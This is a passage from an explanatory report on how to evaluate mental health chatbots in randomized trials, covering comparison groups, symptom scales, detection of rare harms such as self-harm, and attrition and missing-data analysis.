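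Kai was also available at any hour, and its users spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it, while the therapy groups met at fixed times and some students complained about the commute. These differences are real advantages of the chatbot for a university choosing between the two services, but they make it hard for a researcher to tell whether its conversations are as good as a therapist's. HCPLive's *Conversational AI Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* identifies Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the trial.

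### Two trials of access against no access

The largest of these trials took place in Mexico. For *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress through Facebook and Instagram. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app with a CBT-based chatbot, a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The others got it after six months, so they were in effect on a waitlist.

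Access to the app improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, averaged over surveys at one, two and six months. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without it. Severe symptoms also became less common, which is some reassurance that the average did not hide a group of women whom the app harmed.

Women who have received a free app may give the answers they think researchers want. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this by telling a random subset of the women the study's main hypothesis, which did not increase the measured effect. The effect was no larger among women who were more inclined to give socially desirable answers. The researchers also point to outcomes that are hard to fake, such as performance on a timed attention test, but this argument is weaker because the app had no significant effect on that test when they pooled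 the surveys.

These checks make it unlikely that women reported feeling better just to be polite. They don't rule out an expectation effect, in which a woman does feel better because she believes the app will help. The evidence from timing is mixed. Women with access were 10 percentage points more likely to report a happy mood after only a week, which is very fast for learning new skills. But the benefit was still 0.25 standard deviations at six months, when at most a tenth of the women were using the app, and one might expect a boost from belief alone to have faded by then. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that women had kept up habits the app taught them, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines, and the surveys support this.

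The treatment and comparison groups can also differ in the other care they receive. Women with access to Mindsurf became about a third more likely to see a psychotherapist in a given month, an increase of 5 percentage points. Angelucci and colleagues calculate that this explains little of the improvement. Still, the 0.29 is the total effect of offering the app, including any effect of the additional human therapy.

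Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot encourages healthy habits and contact with other people. In fall 2024 they randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to the app or a waitlist. After six weeks, the app group reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33). It also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

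The evidence for these gains is fairly weak. The p-values for the six outcomes range from .020 to .047, and none would be significant under the strictest correction for six tests, which requires a value below about .008. Two of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The researchers acknowledge that without an active control, some of the benefit may come from a sense of being supported. They respond that many students described specific improvements in their own words, but students who felt better because they expected to would have written much the same. The lack of any effect on depression is a slightly better argument for the app, because if students had simply wanted to please the researchers, those scores should have improved too.

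### Comparing and pooling the trials

Depression results are easier to compare when they are all reported as points on the questionnaire. Mindsurf's trial used the PHQ-8, which leaves out the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

| Chatbot | Participants | Comparison group | Follow-up | Advantage in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults with clinical symptoms | Waitlist | 4 weeks | 3.5 |
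| Kai | 995 distressed students | Waitlist | 12 weeks | 2.0 |
| Kai | 977 distressed students | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.65 (not significant after correction) |
| Mindsurf | 1,964 women with at least mild distress | Access after six months | 1 to 6 months | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Flourish | 486 students | Waitlist | 6 weeks | Not significant |
| Rosie | 400 pregnant people and new parents | Children's book club | 12 months | 0.23 (not significant) |

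Who a trial recruits seems to matter as well as the comparison group. The Flourish trial used a waitlist but found no effect on depression. Like Rosie's trial, it accepted people whether or not they were distressed, while the trials that required distress or a disorder all found an advantage over waiting. Recruiting people at a low point and comparing them with a waitlist would probably make a chatbot look more effective.

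Meta-analyses combine many such trials into one average. The broadest recent one, *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* by Sohn, Ha and colleagues, found 39 randomized trials and could analyze 38 for depression (7,401 people) and 34 for anxiety (7,621 people). It included trials with any control condition, which makes the sample large but means that its averages compare chatbots with many different alternatives.

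*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, an earlier meta-analysis, covers 18 trials with varied comparison groups. Five used a waitlist, two no treatment and two usual care. Most of the others gave people something to read, usually a book. One had people rate their emotions every day, and one used virtual reality therapy. The pooled effect was 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety.

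In the invented numbers from the first table, a chatbot has an advantage of 3.5 points over a waitlist and 1.5 over an attention control. If 12 of 18 equally large trials use a waitlist and six use an attention control, the average advantage is 2.8 points. If the proportions are reversed, it is 2.2, even though the chatbot is the same. A rise or fall in such averages over the years may therefore only reflect a change in which comparison groups researchers use.

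The same difficulty affects comparisons with human therapy. The review describes the pooled effect on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy, but it lists none of the 18 comparison groups as receiving such therapy, though usual care may have included some. Angelucci and colleagues likewise call Mindsurf's effect comparable to psychotherapy's, based on other people's trials. Such claims compare a chatbot's advantage over its comparison group with therapy's advantage over its own, and the two comparison groups may have received very different things. Only a trial that assigns people to either a chatbot or human therapy, as Kai's did, avoids this problem.

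Separating the trials by type of control is better than averaging over all of them. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* does this and finds that rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.29 standard deviations compared with no treatment. The result was only just significant (p = .047), even though no treatment is an undemanding comparison. Splitting up the trials leaves few in each category, which makes the estimates imprecise.

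### Access to a chatbot and changes to it

Together, these trials are reasonably good evidence that giving distressed people a purpose-built mental health chatbot helps them more than giving them nothing, at least for some weeks. But a company that changes a chatbot's behavior is choosing between the new version and the old one, which its users would otherwise keep using. None of the main trials has a comparison group that kept using an older version of the chatbot.

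The Mexican trial offers some evidence that access to a product can have a clear benefit even when a substantial change to the product has no measurable benefit. After three months, Angelucci and colleagues randomly chose some of the women with Mindsurf to keep the full app for another three months, while the rest kept only the mood diary. The longer access increased use by 39% but had no detectable effect on mental health. Few women were still using the app much by then, so an earlier change might have had more effect.

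A company also cannot compare two versions by looking at separate trials. Suppose that the old version beat a waitlist by 0.30 standard deviations and the new one beat another waitlist by 0.35, in trials with 500 people per group. The comparison carries the uncertainty of both trials, so the 95% interval for the new version's advantage of 0.05 runs from about −0.13 to 0.23. Even that interval could be misleading if the trials recruited different kinds of people, or recruited them in different months, or if one waitlist group had a harder time than the other, as the Israeli students did.

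Randomizing users between the two versions solves these problems. It also makes blinding easier, because everyone has a chatbot and users don't need to know which version they have. But the effect will usually be much smaller. In the invented example, both versions would provide the same attention and raise similar expectations, so an update could only improve on the 1.5 points that come from the content of the conversations. If it made that content a fifth more effective, users' scores would fall by an extra 0.3 points. The standard deviation of PHQ-9 scores in these trials was about 5 points. With that standard deviation, the 16/d² rule gives 33 people per group to detect the chatbot's advantage over a waitlist and about 4,400 to detect the update's benefit.

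## Choosing the outcome: symptom scales, engagement and rare harms

The figure of 4,400 people per group is for a trial that measures PHQ-9 scores, which may be the wrong outcome if the update is supposed to make users less lonely or less dependent on the chatbot. A company also has to decide whether it is looking for a small benefit to many users or a serious harm to a few, because a trial large enough to detect the benefit is often far too small to detect the harm.

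### What the questionnaires ask

The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 measure how often particular symptoms have bothered someone over the past two weeks. The PHQ-9's ninth question is about thoughts of death or self-harm. On both scales, a score of 10 to 14 counts as moderate, according to *Patient-Provider Matching, Engagement, and Outcomes of a Digital Mental Health Treatment Platform*. The World Health Organization's WHO-5 measures well-being instead, with statements such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits."

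| Measure | What it asks about | Range | Period | Minimal important difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | 0 to 27, higher is worse | Two weeks | Usually 5 points; other values run from 1.7 to 6 |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | 0 to 21, higher is worse | Two weeks | Usually 4 points; estimates go as low as 1.5 |
| WHO-5 | Five signs of well-being | 0 to 100, higher is better | Two weeks | 10 points |
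| UCLA loneliness scale, 20 questions | Feeling left out, lacking companionship | 20 to 80, higher is lonelier | None stated | None agreed |
| Scales of dependence on AI | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable, failed attempts to cut back | Varies | Varies | None agreed |

The minimal important difference is the smallest change that patients or clinicians would consider important. Its value is less certain than the round numbers make it seem. *How much change is enough?* notes that NICE, the body that issues clinical guidelines in England, based its proposed threshold for another depression scale solely on the opinion of an expert group.

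Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues (2021), in *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference*, used patients' own reports instead. They pooled two depression trials in which 1,122 people had repeatedly filled in the questionnaires and said whether they felt better than last time. They then found the change in score at which half of the patients said they felt better. It averaged 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but it depended heavily on the starting score. On the PHQ-9, someone who began at 10 needed to fall by 3 points, and someone who began at 20 needed to fall by 8. Even with thresholds adjusted for the starting score, the change in score didn't match the patient's own report of whether she had improved in 28% of cases.

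People answering the UCLA scale report how often they feel lonely, but not over a set period, so their scores may respond slowly to an update released last month. A three-question version, scored from 3 to 9, fits into a short survey but is cruder. Measures of dependence on AI are newer and less settled. They suit a trial comparing two versions of a chatbot, but make little sense for people on a waitlist who don't have one. A high score can be hard to interpret because people also come to rely on things that help them.

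### Reading a null result

A result that is not statistically significant can still rule out benefits above a certain size. In the trial of the maternal health chatbot Rosie, the PHQ-9 interval of −1.05 to 0.59 rules out an average benefit of 5, 3.7 or even 1.7 points, but not 1 point.

These thresholds are for a change in one person, however, while the interval is for the difference between two averages. If Rosie had lowered the scores of a fifth of its users by 5 points and had no effect on the rest, the average difference would have been 1 point, which the trial can't exclude. The median starting score was 3, so at most half of the participants could have dropped 5 points, but a fifth could have.

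The interval also looks less decisive when expressed in standard deviations. With about 190 people per group, its width implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, so it allows a benefit of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The earlier meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials put the average effect on depression at 0.26, which the best-known null result in this field barely excludes. Gallagher notes that the Rosie trial was large enough to detect only moderate effects. The result for moderate to severe depression is even less conclusive. Its prevalence in the Rosie group was 1.28 times that in the book club group, with an interval from 0.70 to 2.36, a range from 30% fewer cases to more than twice as many.

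A company can avoid this ambiguity by deciding in advance what size of effect would change its decision. In the last section's example, a good update lowered scores by an extra 0.3 points. If the update does nothing, the trial would need about 2,100 people per group for the interval to extend only 0.3 points on either side of zero. With a smaller trial, the company couldn't tell a useless update from a worthwhile one.

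### How a good score can mislead

People fill in all of these questionnaires themselves, usually knowing which treatment they are getting. *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, reports that 35 of the 39 trials in the meta-analysis by Sohn, Ha and colleagues had a high risk of bias, mainly for lack of blinding. Even when users don't know which version of a chatbot they have, the conversations can bias their answers. If the affirming version tells a user every evening that she is coping well, she may start to describe herself that way and report fewer symptoms, although she sleeps and eats no better than before.

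Researchers developed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 to assess patients, and most chatbot users are not patients. Bauer-Staeb and colleagues found that people with very low starting scores had an even chance of saying they felt better even if their scores didn't change, and suspect that the scales aren't sensitive enough in this range. The WHO-5 leaves healthy people more room to improve, since a score below 50 already suggests poor well-being, according to *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*. *Web-Based Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Well-being* used it as the primary outcome of a digital trial. *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015) reports that it is available in more than 30 languages, which is useful for a product with users worldwide. WHO (2024) licenses it for noncommercial use, so a company might need permission.

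Using every questionnaire at several follow-ups would again risk chance findings, so researchers should name one scale and one date as the primary outcome before the trial starts. They should be less strict when looking for harms, because a strict correction for multiple tests makes harms easier to overlook. The Rosie researchers reported the higher number of pregnancy complications in the chatbot group as a hypothesis to test, which was a sensible compromise.

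An average can also improve while some users get worse. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* reports a small pilot in which the 15 women who had the chatbot improved by an average of 0.67 points on the PHQ-9. One woman's score rose from 4 (minimal depression) to 12 (moderate), so the other 14 must have improved by about 1.3 points on average. A single case can't show that the chatbot caused the decline, but a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know that anyone had got worse.

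A trial can detect such harm by comparing the share of people in each group who deteriorate. Suppose an update lowers symptom scores by half a point for 95% of users and raises them by 5 points for the other 5%. The average improves by about 0.2 points, so the update looks mildly beneficial. If the share of users who worsen by at least 5 points also rises from 10% to 14%, a trial needs about 1,060 people per group to detect that rise, compared with about 7,900 to detect the improvement in the average.

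### Behavior, records and adverse events

Of the outcomes that don't depend on how people describe their mood, usage is the easiest to record, but it is a poor surrogate for benefit. Gallagher describes a text-message agent at a Philadelphia hospital that 98.6% of 290 new mothers used at least once. About the same share of the Rosie group used Rosie, yet that group had no detectable benefit. Rosie's heavier users slept half an hour longer and scored 1.63 points higher on anxiety, but the amount of use wasn't randomized, so it may not have caused either difference.

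Actions outside the product, such as phoning a sister or returning to work, are closer to what matters, though researchers often have to ask people about them. With hospital and death records, researchers don't have to ask, and they can include people who would never answer a survey. The person who enters the diagnosis also usually doesn't know about the trial. But records only include events that reach a doctor or coroner, so a chatbot that urges people to seek care could increase recorded injuries even if no more injuries occur.

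Most digital trials have recorded adverse events poorly, and many didn't ask about them systematically. An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not the treatment caused it. SmarterArticles describes a 2026 review that gathered 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and cataloged 22 types of harm. The reviewers concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

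In a typical drug trial, a doctor reviews each serious adverse event and judges whether the drug was responsible. This works for a sudden allergic reaction but not for a suicide attempt by someone already at risk, because the attempt might have happened anyway. In *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016) expected several hundred attempts in their trial and concluded that only comparing rates between the groups could show whether their programs did harm.

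### More self-harm after an offer of help

Their trial tested two promising ways of preventing self-harm. One drew on dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), a structured treatment that teaches people to manage painful emotions. Individual and group DBT had reduced repeated self-harm among volunteers in earlier trials. The new trial was meant to find out whether a health system could offer something much cheaper to everyone at risk.

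Software at four US health systems searched patients' records for adults who had told their clinic, on the ninth PHQ-9 question, that they had thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days or nearly every day. It randomly assigned 18,882 of them to three groups before anyone had contacted them about the study:

- People in usual care heard nothing and carried on with whatever treatment they had.
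- People in the care management group got an offer of regular online messages from a clinician, who assessed their risk and encouraged them to keep up with appointments.
- People in the skills training group got an offer of a website with videos about four DBT skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, and messages from a coach.

Everyone could still use any other care. As the outcome, Simon and colleagues measured each person's first act of self-harm, fatal or not, within 18 months, using health records, insurance claims and death certificates. They had planned for 6,500 people per group, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction from an expected risk of 3.8%. They compared people by assigned group, whether or not they accepted the offer (an intention-to-treat analysis).

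Simon, Shortreed and colleagues reported the results in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). A summary from Duke University gives the estimated risks, which account for people who left their health system early.

| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| People who harmed themselves | 162 | 172 | 206 |
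| Estimated risk over 18 months | 3.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Hazard ratio against usual care (97.5% interval) | | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Took up the offer | | 31% | 39% |
| Still taking part after three months | | 26% | 12% |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups. People offered skills training harmed themselves at a 29% higher rate than people who got no offer, which means about one extra person harmed themselves for every 120 offers. The confidence intervals are 97.5% rather than 95% because the researchers tested two programs.

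The lower end of that interval is only just above 1, so the result could be due to chance or to a bias in the records. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) considers whether people in contact with a coach might be more willing to go to a hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. It reports two further analyses, planned in advance, to check this. The first counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, where people have less choice about seeking care, and found a ratio of 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91). The second added injuries and poisonings not recorded as self-harm, and found a ratio of 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Neither is significant, but people's willingness to seek care doesn't easily explain the result for severe self-harm. The lower ratio on the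 broader measure means there could still be some bias in how doctors recorded intent.

It is unclear why a few videos and friendly messages would do harm. In both programs, the risk was highest among people who started and gave up within three months, and lowest among people who declined the offer. The researchers, quoted by the British research blog National Elf Service, suggested that such limited help disappointed some patients and left them "more discouraged". The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if people in the worst state were the most likely to try a program and drop it. An editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) argues that the delivery of the programs may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them.

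Most of the easier measures would have missed the harm. More people took up skills training than care management, so a company choosing between them on early uptake would have picked the one with more self-harm. If the primary outcome had been severe self-harm, the trial would have found no significant difference. The trial's safety monitoring also produced confusing results. An ethics board had required the interim analyses to leave out people who had actively declined a program. Those people had the lowest risk, and the usual care group had nobody to leave out, so the exclusion made both programs look more dangerous than they were. When a warning signal appeared at the last scheduled check, in spring 2019, the team put these people back into the data. The signal then dropped below the threshold, and the trial continued.

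A chatbot that offers a distressed user a breathing exercise and some encouragement is giving help broadly similar to Simon and colleagues' program. The chatbot may well do better, because it can respond to what the person writes. But Simon and colleagues also had good reasons to expect their program to help, and a company with less evidence for its update should not be more confident than they were.

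### How many people a rare harm takes

That trial could detect an effect on self-harm because about 3% of its participants harmed themselves. Suicide in the general population is far rarer. Suppose that it strikes 14 in 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate, and that an update reduces it by 10%, to 12.6. The formula for a yes-or-no outcome, with the more exact 15.7 in place of 16, gives

n ≈ 15.7 × 0.000133 / (0.000014)² ≈ 10.7 million people per group for a year.

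About 1,500 people would die in one group and 1,350 in the other. The size of the trial depends on how many events it needs. To detect a proportional reduction r in a rare outcome, the comparison group needs roughly 16/r² events, however rare the outcome is. An outcome that is ten times rarer therefore requires ten times as many people.

| Outcome and starting rate | People per group to detect a 10% change | 25% change | 50% change |
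|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide, 14 in 100,000 a year | 10.7 million | 1.6 million | 340,000 |
| Self-harm among outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, 3.1% in 18 months | 47,000 | 6,900 | 1,500 |
| Contact with a crisis service after a flagged post, 16% | 8,600 | 1,400 | 390 |

The largest chatbot companies have enough users for the top row. But they don't know which of their users have died, and finding out would mean matching accounts to death records. They would also have to keep millions of people on the old version for a year. Even then, a 10% effect on suicide is a lot to expect from one update.

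The second row is more realistic. If a company could enroll users with a risk like that of Simon and colleagues' patients, 6,900 per group would be enough to detect a 25% change in self-harm. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so about 9 million weekly users would include enough of them, if all of them agreed to take part. The company would have to confirm their risk with a questionnaire, because at that prevalence most users a classifier flags are false positives, and including them would dilute the effect.

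### When nothing bad happens

Small trials often report that no participant came to serious harm. Suppose the true probability of a harm is p for each person. The chance of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest rate reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which also gave the 0.5% limit in the audit of Ash. If 100 people use a chatbot and none attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which is about the 18-month risk of self-harm among usual-care patients in the Simon trial. To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, a trial would need 30,000 people and no cases.

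The rule bounds the total rate of the harm, but estimating how much of it the chatbot causes still requires a comparison group. The rule also assumes that researchers checked for the harm. If a trial relies on participants to email the researchers when something goes wrong, zero reports could mean that nothing happened or that those affected didn't write.

### What contact with a crisis line can stand in for

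Because deaths are rare, a trial of a safety feature will usually have to use an intermediate outcome. In Koko's experiment, 16% of the flagged users in the control group said they had tried a crisis service, and an ordinary trial could detect a difference from that rate. If the feature is meant to connect people with a helpline, contact with one is a fair test of whether it does so.

An increase in helpline calls is weak evidence that users are safer. Callers may hang up after ten minutes on hold, or the call may not help. An update that leaves people more distressed could also increase calls. A trial should therefore count calls among everyone assigned to each version and also measure distress.

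Answers to the ninth PHQ-9 question, on suicidal thoughts, are another candidate, and they clearly predict risk. Simon and colleagues cite research in which nearly 4% of patients who reported frequent thoughts attempted suicide within a year. But a measure can predict an outcome well and still not change with it when someone intervenes. If an update makes users more reluctant to mention suicide, their answers will improve without any reduction in their risk.

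Intermediate outcomes are therefore more useful for rejecting an update than for approving it. If a feature meant to get people to call a helpline doesn't increase calls in a large trial, it is very unlikely to save lives that way. If calls do increase, the company has a reason to keep the feature and follow the users for longer.

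## Attrition and missing data

Trials that follow users for longer also lose more of them, which researchers call attrition. Some people stop using the product, and some stop answering the study's questions. Researchers still know how a woman is doing if she deletes the chatbot but fills in every survey. They lose that information if she ignores the surveys, even if she chats every night.

In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) distinguished participants who stop using a program from those who stop answering the study's questions. He proposed as a law that any trial of an online health program will lose a substantial share of its participants in one way or the other. He expected the two losses to go together, because people who lose interest in a program also lose interest in questions about it. One of his examples was MoodGYM, a depression website with five modules. Of 19,607 people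 who came across it online, 97 (0.5%) completed all five, compared with 41 of 182 (22.5%) in a trial of the same site.

### How quickly people leave

Phone apps lose people just as fast. In *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps*, Baumel, Muench and colleagues (2019) obtained independent usage data for 93 popular Android apps. For the median app, 3.9% of the people who installed it opened it on day 15, and 3.3% on day 30. These figures miss many occasional users, but even so, few people can have kept using the app.

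People who join a study also leave quickly if it runs entirely on their phones. Pratap, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2020), in *Indicators of retention in remote digital health studies*, pooled eight US studies with 109,914 participants, who typically stayed active for 5.5 days. Each study collected its data through an app, so participants who stopped using the app also stopped providing data.

Attrition still seems to be a problem for chatbots based on language models. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, followed people who had signed up for Clare, a mental health chatbot that users can text or call. Of 348 active users, 53 (15.2%) met the study's criteria of continued use and completed surveys after four weeks, and 21 (6.0%) did after eight. These figures don't separate people who stopped using Clare from those who only stopped completing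 surveys. The data are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may hold people's interest better.

The people who stayed with Clare longest were less distressed at the start. On a 12-point scale of depression and anxiety, the 53 people in the four-week group started at an average of 6.25, while the 21 in the eight-week group started at 5.05 and ended at 3.86. Half of the 2.4-point difference between 6.25 and 3.86 therefore comes from a change in who was answering. Schäfer and colleagues avoided counting this as improvement by comparing the same people over time.

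*Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, Jewell and Huberty, 2026) reports a much higher figure for an app called Mental, where users came back for another session after 92.6% of sessions. But someone with 100 sessions adds 99 returns to this figure, while someone who tries the chatbot once adds only one non-return. If each user has one last session, the rate is 1 minus the number of users divided by the number of sessions. With 5,082 users and 59,602 sessions, that gives 91.5%, close to the reported figure. Counted by person, 69.4% returned after their first session, and all of them were paying subscribers.

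### Why trials keep people longer

Randomized trials have much lower attrition. Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz (2020), in *Attrition and adherence in smartphone-delivered interventions for mental health problems*, reviewed 70 trials and found that 24.1% of participants were lost at short-term follow-up and 35.5% at later follow-up. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, reviewed 41 chatbot trials and found that the chatbot groups lost 21.8% of their participants, though their search ended in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

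These averages are a poor guide to any single trial. HCPLive's *Mental Health Apps Gain High Uptake but Struggle With Adherence, Retention* (2025) describes a review of 79 trials in which 28.4% of participants were missing by follow-up, but the plausible range for a new trial was 3% to 84%. Published trials may also have lower dropout than unpublished ones. *Dropout rates in clinical trials of smartphone apps for depressive symptoms* (2020) gives a pooled rate of 26.2%, which rises to 47.8% after a statistical correction for trials that seem to be missing from the literature.

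Trials keep people partly because of whom they recruit. Before a trial begins, participants usually have to read a consent form and answer a long questionnaire, which deters people who are only curious. Researchers then send reminders, sometimes phone, and often pay participants. Members of a paid panel earn money by answering the next survey, whereas an ordinary user who gets bored loses nothing by leaving. In the studies that Pratap and colleagues pooled, people referred by their doctors stayed for a median of 44 days, compared with 4 days for people who had found the studies themselves.

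It is risky to generalize from a paid panel to ordinary users, because the two groups may keep using a product at different rates. Suppose a mental health app lowers distress by 3 points in people who are still using it after a month and does nothing for anyone else. If 60% of a trial's participants keep using it, the average benefit is 1.8 points. If 3.3% of ordinary users do, the average is about 0.1. A general-purpose chatbot surely keeps more of its users, since they also use it for things like recipes and homework. Even so, people paid to discuss their feelings with a chatbot every day may respond to an update differently from people who choose to.

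### Analyzing everyone who was assigned

When many people stop using a product, analyzing only those who continued makes the comparison no longer random, because people who persist differ from people who quit. An intention-to-treat analysis, like the one in Simon and colleagues' self-harm trial, avoids this by comparing people by assigned group. Risk in that trial varied with how far patients took up the program, so an analysis by use would have been badly misleading.

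Linardon and Fuller-Tyszkiewicz compared the two approaches in trials that reported both and found that effect sizes differed by 0.18 on average. This difference is more than two-thirds of the pooled effect of chatbots on depression (0.26), though they describe it as "only" 0.18.

Eysenbach objected that intention-to-treat analysis understates what a product does for the people who keep using it. He suggested letting uninterested users drop out first, then randomly withdrawing the product from half of those who remain. He noted that this works only if the benefit disappears along with the product, which apparently did not happen in the Mexican trial of Mindsurf.

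Intention-to-treat analysis accounts for people who stop using the product, but it still requires an outcome for everyone. Eysenbach used "intention-to-treat" for an analysis that assumes a neutral or bad outcome for anyone lost to follow-up. This assumption penalizes whichever group loses more people. In the MoodGYM trial, researchers could reach 89.3% of the control group after six weeks but only 74.7% of the MoodGYM group.

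### A useless update that looks good

Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 people to the old version of a chatbot and 1,000 to an update that doesn't affect anyone's symptoms. In each group, 700 people would score 5 and 300 would score 15 on a symptom scale where higher is worse. But the update annoys people in distress, and half of them leave without answering the final survey.

| | Old version | Updated version |
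|---|---|---|
| Score 5 and answer | 700 | 700 |
| Score 15 and answer | 300 | 150 |
| Score 15 and leave | 0 | 150 |
| Average among those who answer | 8.0 | 6.76 |
| Average among everyone | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The updated group's average is (700 × 5 + 150 × 15) / 850 = 6.76, so the update appears to lower symptoms by 1.24 points.

The usual remedies are multiple imputation and full-information maximum likelihood. Both normally assume that data are missing at random, a confusing name for the following condition:

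P(answers | outcome, recorded data) = P(answers | recorded data).

Data are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded data, those who respond and those who don't have similar outcomes. This assumption can hold even if people in distress leave more often, as long as the recorded data account for the difference.

In multiple imputation, the analyst fits a model that predicts the final score from the assigned group, the starting score, earlier surveys and anything else that is relevant. For each missing person, the computer draws a score from the range the model considers plausible. It repeats this to create, say, 50 completed datasets, and the analyst estimates the update's effect in each and averages the results. With m datasets,

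total variance = average variance within a dataset + (1 + 1/m) × variance between datasets.

The second term widens the confidence interval to reflect the uncertainty about the missing scores.

Full-information maximum likelihood finds the averages, variances and correlations that make all the observed answers most probable, without filling in the missing ones. It uses every answer each person gave. A woman who answered in weeks 0 and 2 but not in week 4 still helps to estimate the result for week 4, because the model includes the correlation between the surveys. With the same variables and assumptions, this method and multiple imputation usually give similar results.

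In the example, whether either method works depends on when the distress began. If the 300 people already scored 15 at the start and researchers recorded it, either method would predict about 15 for those who left and recover the true average of 8.0. If instead everyone started out alike and the 300 became distressed during the trial, nothing in the data would distinguish the people who left, so both methods would give them an average of 6.76 and the false gain would remain.

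Dropout can be related to participants' condition at the start of a study or to how they change during it. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, a trial with 285 participants, those missing after a month had started with an average depression score of 9.57, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. Researchers can adjust for that difference. In *Dynamic Indicators of Adherence and Retention in Adults*, a study of a depression app, Hamitouche, Barkat and colleagues (2025) found that people who improved during the study stayed longer, although they had started out more depressed. This is harder to adjust for, because a model based only on starting scores would have predicted that the wrong people would leave. Short, frequent surveys help because they may detect a decline before someone drops out.

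### How wrong could the result be?

The data can't show whether outcomes are missing at random, because the necessary evidence is in the missing answers. Analysts can instead ask how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. In the example, suppose the 150 people who left scored δ points worse, on average, than those who answered. The update's apparent benefit is then

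1.24 − 0.15δ,

which falls to zero when δ is about 8.2. Readers can then judge whether so large a gap is believable. It often wouldn't be, though in this example it is exactly right. In *Long-term participant retention and engagement patterns*, which reports a study of people with depression, the least engaged participants scored 4 points higher on a depression scale than the others. A gap of 4 points would reduce the apparent benefit to 0.64.

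The most cautious approach is to try every possible score for the people whose data are missing. If the scale runs from 0 to 27, the updated group's true average must lie between 5.75 and 9.80, so the update could have lowered scores by as much as 2.25 points or raised them by as much as 1.80. This range is certain to include the true effect for these 2,000 people, but it is usually too wide to be useful.

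The economist David Lee found a way to narrow it by asking about fewer people, namely those who would answer under either version. In the updated group, 85% answered, compared with 100% in the old group. Suppose the update can make people leave but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. Everyone who answered in the updated group would then also have answered under the old version. The old group, however, includes people whom the update would have driven away, and their share of those who answered is

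(1.00 − 0.85) / 1.00 = 15%.

Nobody knows which 150 people these are, so Lee's method removes 150 from each end of the distribution in turn:

- Without the 150 highest scores, the old group averages (700 × 5 + 150 × 15) / 850 = 6.76, and the difference between the groups is 6.76 − 6.76 = 0.
- Without the 150 lowest scores, it averages (550 × 5 + 300 × 15) / 850 = 8.53, and the difference is 6.76 − 8.53 = −1.76, allowing for rounding.

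The update's effect on people who would answer with or without the update therefore lies between −1.76 and 0. Since the range includes zero, the trial hasn't shown any benefit. In a real trial, sampling error would widen the range. The range also doesn't cover the people who left, who may be the ones the company most needs to know about.

These bounds require random assignment and the assumption that the update doesn't cause some people to leave and others to stay. That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the old version's flattery irritates 100 contented users, who score 5, and they leave. The blunter update keeps them but drives away 100 distressed users, who score 15. Both groups lose 10%, so Lee's method trims nothing. The old group now averages 8.33 and the updated group 7.22, which gives an estimated benefit of 1.11 points even though the update changed no one's score. Equal losses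 are therefore reassuring only if similar people left both groups.

### When the update drives people away

Trials that compare an app with a waitlist usually lose more people from the app group. One likely reason is that using an app takes more effort than waiting. In the review of 79 trials, people given an app were 1.49 times as likely to drop out as people on a waitlist, although this varied widely between trials. App groups lost a similar share of people to groups given a placebo app or an active treatment.

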